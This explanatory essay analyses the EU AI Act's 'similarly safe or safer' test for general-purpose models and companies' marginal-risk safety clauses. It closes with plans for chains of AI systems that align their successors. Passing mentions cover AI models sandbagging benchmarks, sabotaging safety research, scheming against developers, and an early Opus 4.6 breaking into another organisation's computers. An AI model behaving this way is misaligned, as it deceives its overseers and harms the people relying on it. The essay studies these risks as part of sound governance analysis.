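The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce that risk. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

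The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on July 10, 2025, explains how developers can do this. The test is in the Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Signing is voluntary, but in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers who show compliance in other ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. Meta had not signed by late July 2026, the journalist Joana Soares reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

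Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the process. Every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

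### The conditions

A developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. A model can therefore pass the test for biological weapons risk but fail it for cyberattack risk. The developer compares one specific version of each model, because two versions of the same model may have different tools or safeguards.

A model can serve as the reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

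1. It has completed the full assessment, its developer has found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office (the Commission body that enforces these rules) has received a report on it, called a Model Report. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication also meets this condition, even without a full assessment.
2. The developer has sufficient visibility into the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities (its behavioural tendencies), affordances (such as the tools it can use) and safeguards.
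3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The chapter assumes that a developer has sufficient visibility into its own models. To use someone else's model as the reference, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights, so the reference will rarely be a competitor's model.

The new model must meet three further conditions:

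1. *Scenarios.* After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
2. *Benchmark scores.* On relevant light-weight benchmarks (quick standard tests), which must be at least state of the art, all its scores are lower than or equal to the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
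3. *Other differences.* The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The developer must also leave a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

Lower scores count in a model's favour because the benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer, calls them "capability benchmarks". The third condition covers alignment, as a propensity.

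### What a qualifying model can skip

| Usual requirement | Exemption |
|---|---|
| Independent experts evaluate the model, unless the developer has searched and found nobody qualified | For each risk where the model qualifies |
| After release, outside evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk where the model qualifies |
| The AI Office gets an updated Model Report every six months if the model is among the developer's most capable | If the model qualifies for every identified risk |
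| The developer publishes a summary of the Model Report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | If the model qualifies |
| The developer publishes a summary of its safety framework on the same basis | If all of its models qualify |

The developer must still identify the risks, run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies its use of the test, condition by condition.

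The chapter lets developers avoid duplicating earlier assessments that are still appropriate, but it does not clearly excuse a qualifying model from any of the developer's own evaluations. METR's sample policy is more lenient, allowing "lighter-touch evaluations" to confirm that the model stays within established bounds, though METR warns that the sample may not fully follow the Code.

A separate exemption from the chapter's security requirements uses a different baseline. It covers any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model.

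### A smaller model beside a larger one

Suppose a developer trains two models, Large and Small, and offers both through the same service with the same filters. The developer has completed the full assessment of Large, accepted the risks, and given the AI Office its Model Report. On a hacking benchmark, Large solves 60 percent of the tasks and Small solves 42 percent.

Large meets the conditions for a reference. Small creates no new scenario, because an attacker could do anything with Large that they could do with Small. Small also scores lower and refuses harmful requests as reliably as Large. It therefore qualifies as similarly safe or safer for the risk of cyberattacks, and the developer can repeat the comparison for each of the other risks.

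Fairly ordinary changes to the release could reverse this result:

- If the developer let people download Small's weights, they could strip out its safeguards. That is a new scenario, so Small would fail at the first condition.
- If extra training in programming raised Small's hacking score to 66 percent, it would fail at the second condition for cyberattacks but might still qualify for biological weapons.
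- If the developer gave Small a cheaper and weaker filter, it would fail at the third condition.

Price could also matter, because the chapter lists the number of users as a possible source of risk. A cheap model with ten times as many users might fail the third condition even with identical safeguards.

The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith submit the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. On a strict reading, Small could not rely on Large until the Office had received Large's full report.

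### A more capable successor with better alignment scores

Suppose Large's successor obeys harmful instructions half as often as Large and does better on every alignment test, but solves 80 percent of the hacking tasks. It fails the second condition for cyberattacks, because a gain of 20 points is not minor. It would also fail the first if it could carry out whole attacks that used to need an expert.

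Better alignment cannot make up for this, since a model has to meet all three conditions. Compared with Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview was better aligned but would fail in the same way because it was much better at hacking.

A developer can still release a model that fails the test, but it must first complete the full process, normally with external evaluators, and find the risks acceptable. Better alignment can count as evidence in that process. The successor could then become a reference for later models. It might also qualify straight away for a single risk, such as manipulation, if it met all three conditions for that risk.

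Smaller gains are harder to judge. If two models each attempt 100 tasks and solve about 60 percent, the measured difference between them is uncertain by about plus or minus 14 points. With 10,000 tasks each, the uncertainty falls to about 1.4 points. A developer should not treat a 10-point gain on the smaller test as harmless just because it lies within the margin of error. The chapter calls for a *negligible* margin plus a safety margin, so an imprecise test should count against the new model.

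### How the comparison depends on an absolute judgement

The comparison can support a claim about absolute risk because the developer has normally already judged the reference model's risk acceptable. If *T* is the highest acceptable risk, the reasoning is:

*R(reference) ≤ T and R(new) ≤ R(reference), so R(new) ≤ T*

If the new model may be riskier by a small margin *m*, the conclusion weakens to *R(new) ≤ T + m*. The new model's risk is then guaranteed to be within the limit *T* only if the reference model's risk was at least *m* below it. The safety margin that developers must include when they first accept a risk helps meet this condition.

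The chains of predicates behind American medical devices often lead back to products that nobody had systematically assessed. The European chapter has a similar gap in its exception for models on the market before July 10, 2025. That gap matters less each year as the frontier advances. The most advanced models at the time included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a new model that scores no higher than they did is now far behind.

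A more lasting weakness is that the developer chooses *T*. The developer must define measurable levels of risk, include at least one that the model has not reached, and explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. But the chapter sets no common limit, so two developers could accept different amounts of risk. Martino Lena objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026) that providers' own criteria still partly define compliance, and proposes a public taxonomy to make their choices visible.

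A model can also lose its status as a reference, for example if a serious incident shows that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it, or to complete the checks that those models skipped. This is stricter than the American rule for medical devices, which lets makers use many recalled products as predicates. Six months is still a long time in AI, and the period begins only once the reference has lost its status, which can be long after the incident. Anthropic, for example, took seven months to discover that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's computers.

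### Concentrating effort on the most capable models

*The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) gives the main argument for the test. Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, imagines that Anthropic trains an Opus, a Sonnet and a Haiku model together. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it can put most of its effort into Opus.

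This saves scarce expertise. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and it covers cases where some developers can't find a qualified outsider to carry them out. The European Commission has asked experts to help develop requirements for these evaluators. Testing three closely related models externally would probably reveal less than testing the most capable one thoroughly.

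The need for such a filter may grow. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They would prefer the Commission to update the threshold or find better ways to identify the most advanced models. Until it does, the test at least reduces the work on models well behind the frontier.

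### Light benchmarks and fewer outside checks

The test relies partly on quick benchmarks, and METR notes that benchmark scores do not map clearly to real-world harm. A model might score no higher than the reference model on questions about viruses but be much better at guiding a beginner through laboratory work.

Benchmarks can also become too easy. If both models solve 98 percent of the tasks, the new one meets the second condition even when it is far more capable. Anthropic had this problem with Model 2. A model that deliberately underperformed on the benchmarks would also look safer.

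The chapter partly guards against these problems by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and testing methods that minimise the risk of deliberate underperformance. The third condition also requires developers to account for dangerous abilities that they know about but the benchmarks miss, though a model could still pass with a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed.

The exemptions make such a mistake harder to find. If a developer wrongly concludes that a model qualifies, no outsider has to test the model before release, and the public may never see a summary of the assessment. Only the AI Office is sure to receive the justification. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers already have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that their results are hard to compare. Comparing two models from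 the same developer avoids much of that difficulty, because the developer can run the same tests on both. But the Office would still struggle to tell whether different developers mean the same thing by a "minor" gain. One inexpensive remedy would be for outsiders to check a random sample of the models that developers say qualify.

### Whether references can form a chain

The chapter does not make clear whether a model that qualified by comparison can serve as the reference for another. If it can, small permitted gains could add up from model to model, as small losses can with medical devices, without any external evaluation for that risk. If every reference model must have gone through the full process without exemptions, a qualifying model can be at most one such gain above a fully assessed one.

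The wording favours the stricter reading. A reference must have completed the *full* assessment, and the rule on lost references treats exempted checks as missing parts of that assessment. Signatories are also instructed to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could settle the question with guidance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

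The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, says the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and use its formal powers if needed.

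The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. Mondaq reports that some questions concerned independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, the two areas where the test allows developers to do less. A developer that had relied on the test might therefore have had to defend that choice. The Commission has not named the recipients, and the AI Office does not appear to have published any decision or guidance on the test.

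The Office has commented on a different kind of comparison, in which a developer goes further because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. It told signatories at a July meeting that clauses allowing this should apply only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

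The test appears unchanged, and in September 2026 the Commission's website still presented the Code of July 2025. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), amendments to the Act have delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. Those changes concern other duties. The chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027.

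## Company policies that weigh a model against its rivals

Under the European test, a developer usually compares a new model with one of its own. Several leading AI companies have written safety policies that let them take their rivals' releases into account. If attackers can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's model, a company may conclude that its own model adds little risk.

Most of these policies promise extra safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) describes such promises as early attempts, often vague and lightly justified, and says companies should try them out and keep revising them. He contrasts them with risk management in mature industries such as nuclear power, where operators regularly carry out extensive risk assessments.

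### Why the same danger elsewhere might matter

Marginal risk became a common standard in the debate about open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot recall downloaded weights or stop people from stripping out the safeguards, so some people wanted to restrict such releases. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that a fair assessment should compare an open model with closed models and with existing tools such as web search. Showing that an open model can explain how to grow a pathogen proves little if a search engine explains it equally well. The quantity that matters is a difference:

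*marginal risk = R(world with the model) − R(world without it)*

Withholding the model prevents only that difference. It also has a cost, because honest users lose a useful tool.

The argument works only if the alternative is a real substitute. A service that checks its customers' identity is not equivalent to a free download, and a model that answers questions about viruses is not equivalent to one that can guide a beginner through the laboratory work. How long the alternative will last also matters, because the company behind a closed model can strengthen its filters later, while an open model stays available permanently.

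The argument is much weaker for misalignment than for misuse. An attacker refused by one model can use another, but an AI agent that sabotages its developer's safety research does not replace a similar agent at another company. Switching off either agent removes its risk, whatever the other company does.

### OpenAI's clause on adjusting safeguards

OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on April 15, 2025, and confirmed in May 2026 that it was still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, with two capability thresholds for each. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then "sufficiently minimize"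 the risk of severe harm before releasing the model. If a model could create a new kind of danger, it reaches the "Critical" threshold, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A rival's release does not change these thresholds. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, so help that counted as dangerous in 2025 still counts in 2026. But when an internal committee decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold.

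A separate clause, headed "Marginal risk", deals with a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
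- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 percent of would-be attackers, while a rival's are so weak that anyone persistent gets through. A thousand attackers try OpenAI's model first. If everyone it blocks moves on to the rival, all 1,000 eventually get dangerous help, and weakening OpenAI's filters would not change that total. But if half of those it blocks give up, 505 get help, 10 from OpenAI and 495 from the rival. If OpenAI then loosened its filters to stop only 70 percent, the total would rise by 145 to 650, even though its filters would still be stricter than the rival's.

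The clause therefore depends on how many attackers would switch, which OpenAI can hardly measure. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is easier to check, but it gives little protection when the rival is careless.

The clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it (Fortune, 2025). A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues more broadly that the framework isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI does not specify how much assurance its safeguards must provide. Without a specified level, outsiders also cannot tell how far an adjustment would depart from the original standard.

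### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective May 14, 2025, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. If a released model needed stronger safeguards and Anthropic could provide neither those nor an adequate substitute, the company would replace the model with a less capable one. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the required security was in place.

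Under an exception in a footnote to its policy, Anthropic might lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason was that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. If it lowered its requirements, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

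Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated February 24, 2026, made this reasoning central. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations resemble an absolute standard but contain no numbers. One is that a frontier developer should make a strong argument that its models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet several of the recommendations but no longer promises to follow all of them if its rivals do not.

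Anthropic (2026) explained that three problems had combined:

- *Ambiguous tests.* Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- *Slow governments.* Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal discussion of AI safety had made little headway.
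- *Safeguards beyond one company's reach.* RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective July 8, argues that a careful developer can make the world less safe by stopping alone. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument has some force, but any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use it, and most developers probably see themselves that way.

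Under version 3.4, Anthropic must report the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must also:

- describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs;
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment;
- set out any benefits of continuing;
- list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

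If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The Trust is an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

Assessing absolute and marginal risk separately makes it harder to present "no worse than our rivals" as "safe". Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company can use the reports to signal that it considers the industry's risk too high. But reporting a high absolute risk would not by itself stop a release.

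Anthropic has promised to delay "highly capable" models, those that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, in some situations that depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

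Anthropic wrote the new policy to prepare for a close race in which one rival has weak safeguards, but neither promise covers that situation. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this does not commit it to pausing.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind announced the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework on September 22, 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*), and updated the post in April 2026. The framework is based on critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without adequate safeguards. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that some safeguards do much less good if only one developer applies them, and that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This condition was looser than OpenAI's,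 because it did not require the company to stay more protective than a rival.

Meta built the comparison into its risk threshold. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a model reached the highest level of risk, at which Meta would stop development, if it would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic outcome. The outcome also had to be "net new", or impossible with existing tools and resources. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's criteria for its own "net new" test, but gave 2021 as an example of a comparison date. Without a fixed date, a rival's released model can count as an existing tool, so the next model with the same ability may never cross the threshold.

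### Ten developers with a negligible risk each

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 1 in 1,000 without AI, and each of ten developers releases a model that adds 1 in 10,000. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only a tenth of the risk that existed before AI, but together the ten models double that risk.

The total grows faster if each developer may add a tenth of the risk that exists *when it releases its model*, because every release raises the baseline for the next:

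| Models released | Yearly risk if each adds a tenth of the original risk | Yearly risk if each adds a tenth of the current risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 0.26% |
| 30 | 0.40% | 1.74% |

Under the looser rule, the tenth developer may add more than twice as much risk as the first. If each developer releases three models, the risk grows to about 17 times its original level. Chains of medical devices can drift in the same way, but here different companies take the steps, so no company sees its own standard decline.

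Marginal risk can even fall to zero when the total risk is high. Suppose an attacker needs help from only one capable model, and having at least one available raises the yearly risk from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. Once ten such models are available, each developer can correctly say that withdrawing its own wouldn't reduce the risk. Each model's marginal risk is then zero, although together the models have added one percentage point.

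The first developer to release could not honestly have made that excuse, since its model added the full point. But it might have made a similar excuse if it expected a rival to release an equivalent model a month later. If two developers each expect the other to release first, both can justify a release that neither would otherwise have made. Anthropic's old footnote allowed such predictions, since it applied even to a rival merely "on track to imminently pass" a threshold.

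A fixed limit on the total avoids this problem, but the limit has to be divided among developers. If society accepts a yearly risk of no more than 0.15 percent, only 0.05 percentage points are left for AI. If each model adds 0.01 points, the first five developers would use up that allowance and the other five could release nothing. Equal shares would allow each developer 0.005 points, half of what its model adds. Companies would have strong reasons to dispute both the shares and the risk estimates.

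### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power have numerical limits that do not depend on what rivals do. Aviation's limit is one critical failure in a billion hours. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one accident with serious core damage in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

In 1986, regulators set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. That risk is a much more stable baseline than a rival's product, because building another reactor hardly changes how many people die in falls and car crashes, whereas every AI release can change what counts as normal for AI.

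Even under a fixed limit, risk adds up if the limit applies to each unit separately. A hundred reactors that each just meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would together average about one core accident per century. Regulators who want to cap the total risk must also consider how many reactors, or AI developers, there will be.

Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from decades of records on pumps, valves and operators. AI developers have no comparable data on catastrophes, and their policies do not limit how likely one may be. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state an acceptable probability for it. Karnofsky warns that a mature understanding of AI risk could easily take decades.

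A numerical limit could be useful even before anyone can measure the risk precisely, because a company would have to publish its own estimate, which outsiders could challenge. A promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" is much harder to dispute. But a company under pressure to release a model could choose assumptions that bring its estimate just under the limit, so an independent body would have to check the calculation.

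### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested, as one option, that the leading developers agree on a maximum yearly growth in AI capability, with an international authority to back the agreement.

The company returned to the idea on November 22, 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expected that, as soon as 2027, AI might make training advance faster than monitoring, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he did not specify the first limit or a starting date.

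Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman expanded the proposal on November 30. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes its two principles. First, developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would raise that limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Second, they would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman and Brockman argue that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

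They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *N* tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*, then:

*perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)*

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

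Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a shared measure. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from tests on the company's internal code. Perplexity also measures capability, not risk, so protection would come mainly from the safeguards that developers must demonstrate.

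Under an agreed limit, a company would have to demonstrate its safeguards regardless of a rival's progress. But Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. If one developer crossed a limit, the others would face the choice that the marginal-risk clauses were written for, and OpenAI has not said it would give up its clause. An agreement that the White House and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is only "morally binding", in President Trump's words.

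### Anthropic's delay, and what each standard allows

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to strengthen security and improve alignment, and said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

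Amodei does not want to stop AI development altogether, because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small. thezvi replies that the standard Anthropic hopes its rivals will copy is still woefully inadequate.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It adds that Anthropic's October securities filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, the post accepts that the company did postpone something. Anews reports that OpenAI likewise stopped training and testing its strongest models in September to improve safety and security. Both companies accepted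 some competitive disadvantage, but each decided for itself how long to wait.

No company policy clearly required Anthropic's delay. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a pause in training only when the required security was missing. Version 3.4 calls for delay if Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, but Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rule that counted only the risk a model adds to that of rival models would have let Anthropic train on schedule, since its rivals would soon have had similar models. A limit shared by all the companies might have delayed all of them, but nobody had set one.

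The standards differ more sharply when a rival has already released a dangerous model. Suppose the rival's model has weak safeguards and helps novices make a known biological weapon, and another company has an equally capable model ready.

| Standard | What the other company may do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Release with the required safeguards, or lower them under the footnote's exception |
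| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Release with safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones; use marginal risk to justify any high risk that remains, with the extra reporting and approval |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Loosen its safeguards if it meets the four conditions, but keep them stricter than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 version | Possibly leave out some of the framework's safeguards because others have not adopted them |
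| Meta, February 2025 version | Possibly treat the model as below the highest level, because it no longer uniquely enables the harm |
| A pure marginal-risk rule | Release with weak safeguards if nearly all attackers would otherwise use the rival's model |
| A fixed limit on total risk | Release only if the total, including the rival's share, stays within the limit |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Cross the agreed threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards |

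For this threat, version 3.4 is firmer than version 2.2, because Anthropic now says it will maintain or improve its existing protections whatever its rivals do. The newer policy is weaker for more advanced abilities, where it replaces the old promise to pause with recommendations.

Amodei also wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. Companies covered by such a law would have much less reason to keep marginal-risk clauses, since a careful company would no longer have to stop alone. The law would not bind developers in other countries, however, and Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

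## Chains of AI successors, each trusted to align the next

Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed limits would both give safety research more time to catch up with AI capability. Many researchers expect AI systems to do most of that research. Under their plan, people need to align only the first AI, which is about as capable as they are. That AI then builds and aligns a slightly more capable successor, and each successor does the same until the chain reaches systems that no human could have aligned directly.

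### Aligning only the first AI

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic accepts that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult. But he argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They could still read and understand its work, because it would be working in their own field.

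The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such a model an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) and argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build an alignment MVP first and then use its help. This approach might work even if human researchers can't align a superintelligence directly.

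In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer argues that the first AI doesn't have to be trustworthy in every situation. Developers could start with agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that would take an expert 12 months, then ask them to build an agent that is equally reliable on 24-month tasks. Later generations would extend the range to other fields, such as diplomacy. A weaker agent can supervise a stronger one in several ways, such as by setting it forecasting questions from historical records and withholding the answers.

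Trusting an AI more than its makers is a comparative standard, with human researchers as the baseline. Clymer defends it by pointing out that human overseers also make mistakes, leak secrets and sometimes act in bad faith, but he does not estimate the absolute risk. If continued human oversight had a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a handover had a 25 percent chance, the handover would meet this standard, though most people would presumably rather wait if they could.

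### The base case and the step

The plan has the form of a mathematical induction, which needs two premises:

- *Base case.* The first AI is aligned and capable enough to align a successor.
- *Step.* Any AI that is aligned and capable enough to align a successor builds one that is too.

If both are true, every AI in the chain is aligned well enough, however long the chain becomes.

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers what the base case requires. By deferring he means letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. He would start with AIs no smarter than top human experts, because he expects smarter ones to be harder to align. Even AIs at that starting level might work more than 30 times as fast as people.

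Greenblatt tentatively estimates that, after a good start and with perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers, the AIs would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks. But he assumes much of the base case, namely that developers have separately ruled out scheming, in which an AI secretly works against them, and anything else that would make its behaviour in tests misleading. Anthropic's continuity argument is weakest on these points.

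The first AI must also do good work that nobody can easily check. Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard, "fuzzy" tasks in 2025, despite devoting much of its oversight research to them. Carlsmith expects people to be fairly good at judging alignment research that resembles ordinary experimental science. Conceptual research is harder to judge, and experts already disagree about which of it is good. He therefore proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual work.

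Even if the base case holds, a small chance of failure at each step adds up. If each step preserves alignment with probability 0.99, the probability that fifty steps all succeed is:

*0.99^50 ≈ 0.61*

The developer would need a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 per step to have a 95 percent chance of completing all fifty steps. By the 3/*p* rule, confirming that rate would take about 3,000 handovers without a failure, far more than anyone will observe.

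The figure of 0.61 is based on the assumption that the steps succeed or fail independently, which may be too pessimistic. If every step uses the same alignment method, and that method either works every time or fails at the first step, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.99. But later steps may be harder than earlier ones. If the chance of failure starts at 0.1 percent and rises by a tenth of its value at each step, the chain of fifty succeeds with probability of about 0.30.

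### Whether errors shrink or grow

These calculations treat alignment as all or nothing and leave out the possibility that later AIs repair earlier faults. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a range of starting points from which AIs would make their successors better aligned, wiser and more competent than themselves. The first AI could then have faults, as long as later generations removed them faster than new ones appeared.

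A simple model shows what this requires. Let *a* be the share of the old AI's error that survives in its successor, and let *e* be the new error that each step introduces:

*error(new) = a × error(old) + e*

The error settles only if *a* is below 1, at a level *x* where *x* = *ax* + *e*, so *x* = *e*/(1 − *a*). The table starts with an AI that has 5 serious lapses per million tasks and adds 1 at each step.

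| Share of the old error that survives (*a*) | Lapses after 10 steps | Lapses after 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 8.3 | 10.0 | Settles at 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 55 | Grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 28.9 | 1,751 | Grows ever faster |

When *a* is 0.9, every AI corrects some of its predecessor's error, but the chain still ends up with twice as many lapses as it began with. In this example, *a* must be 0.8 or less for the chain to end up no worse than the first AI.

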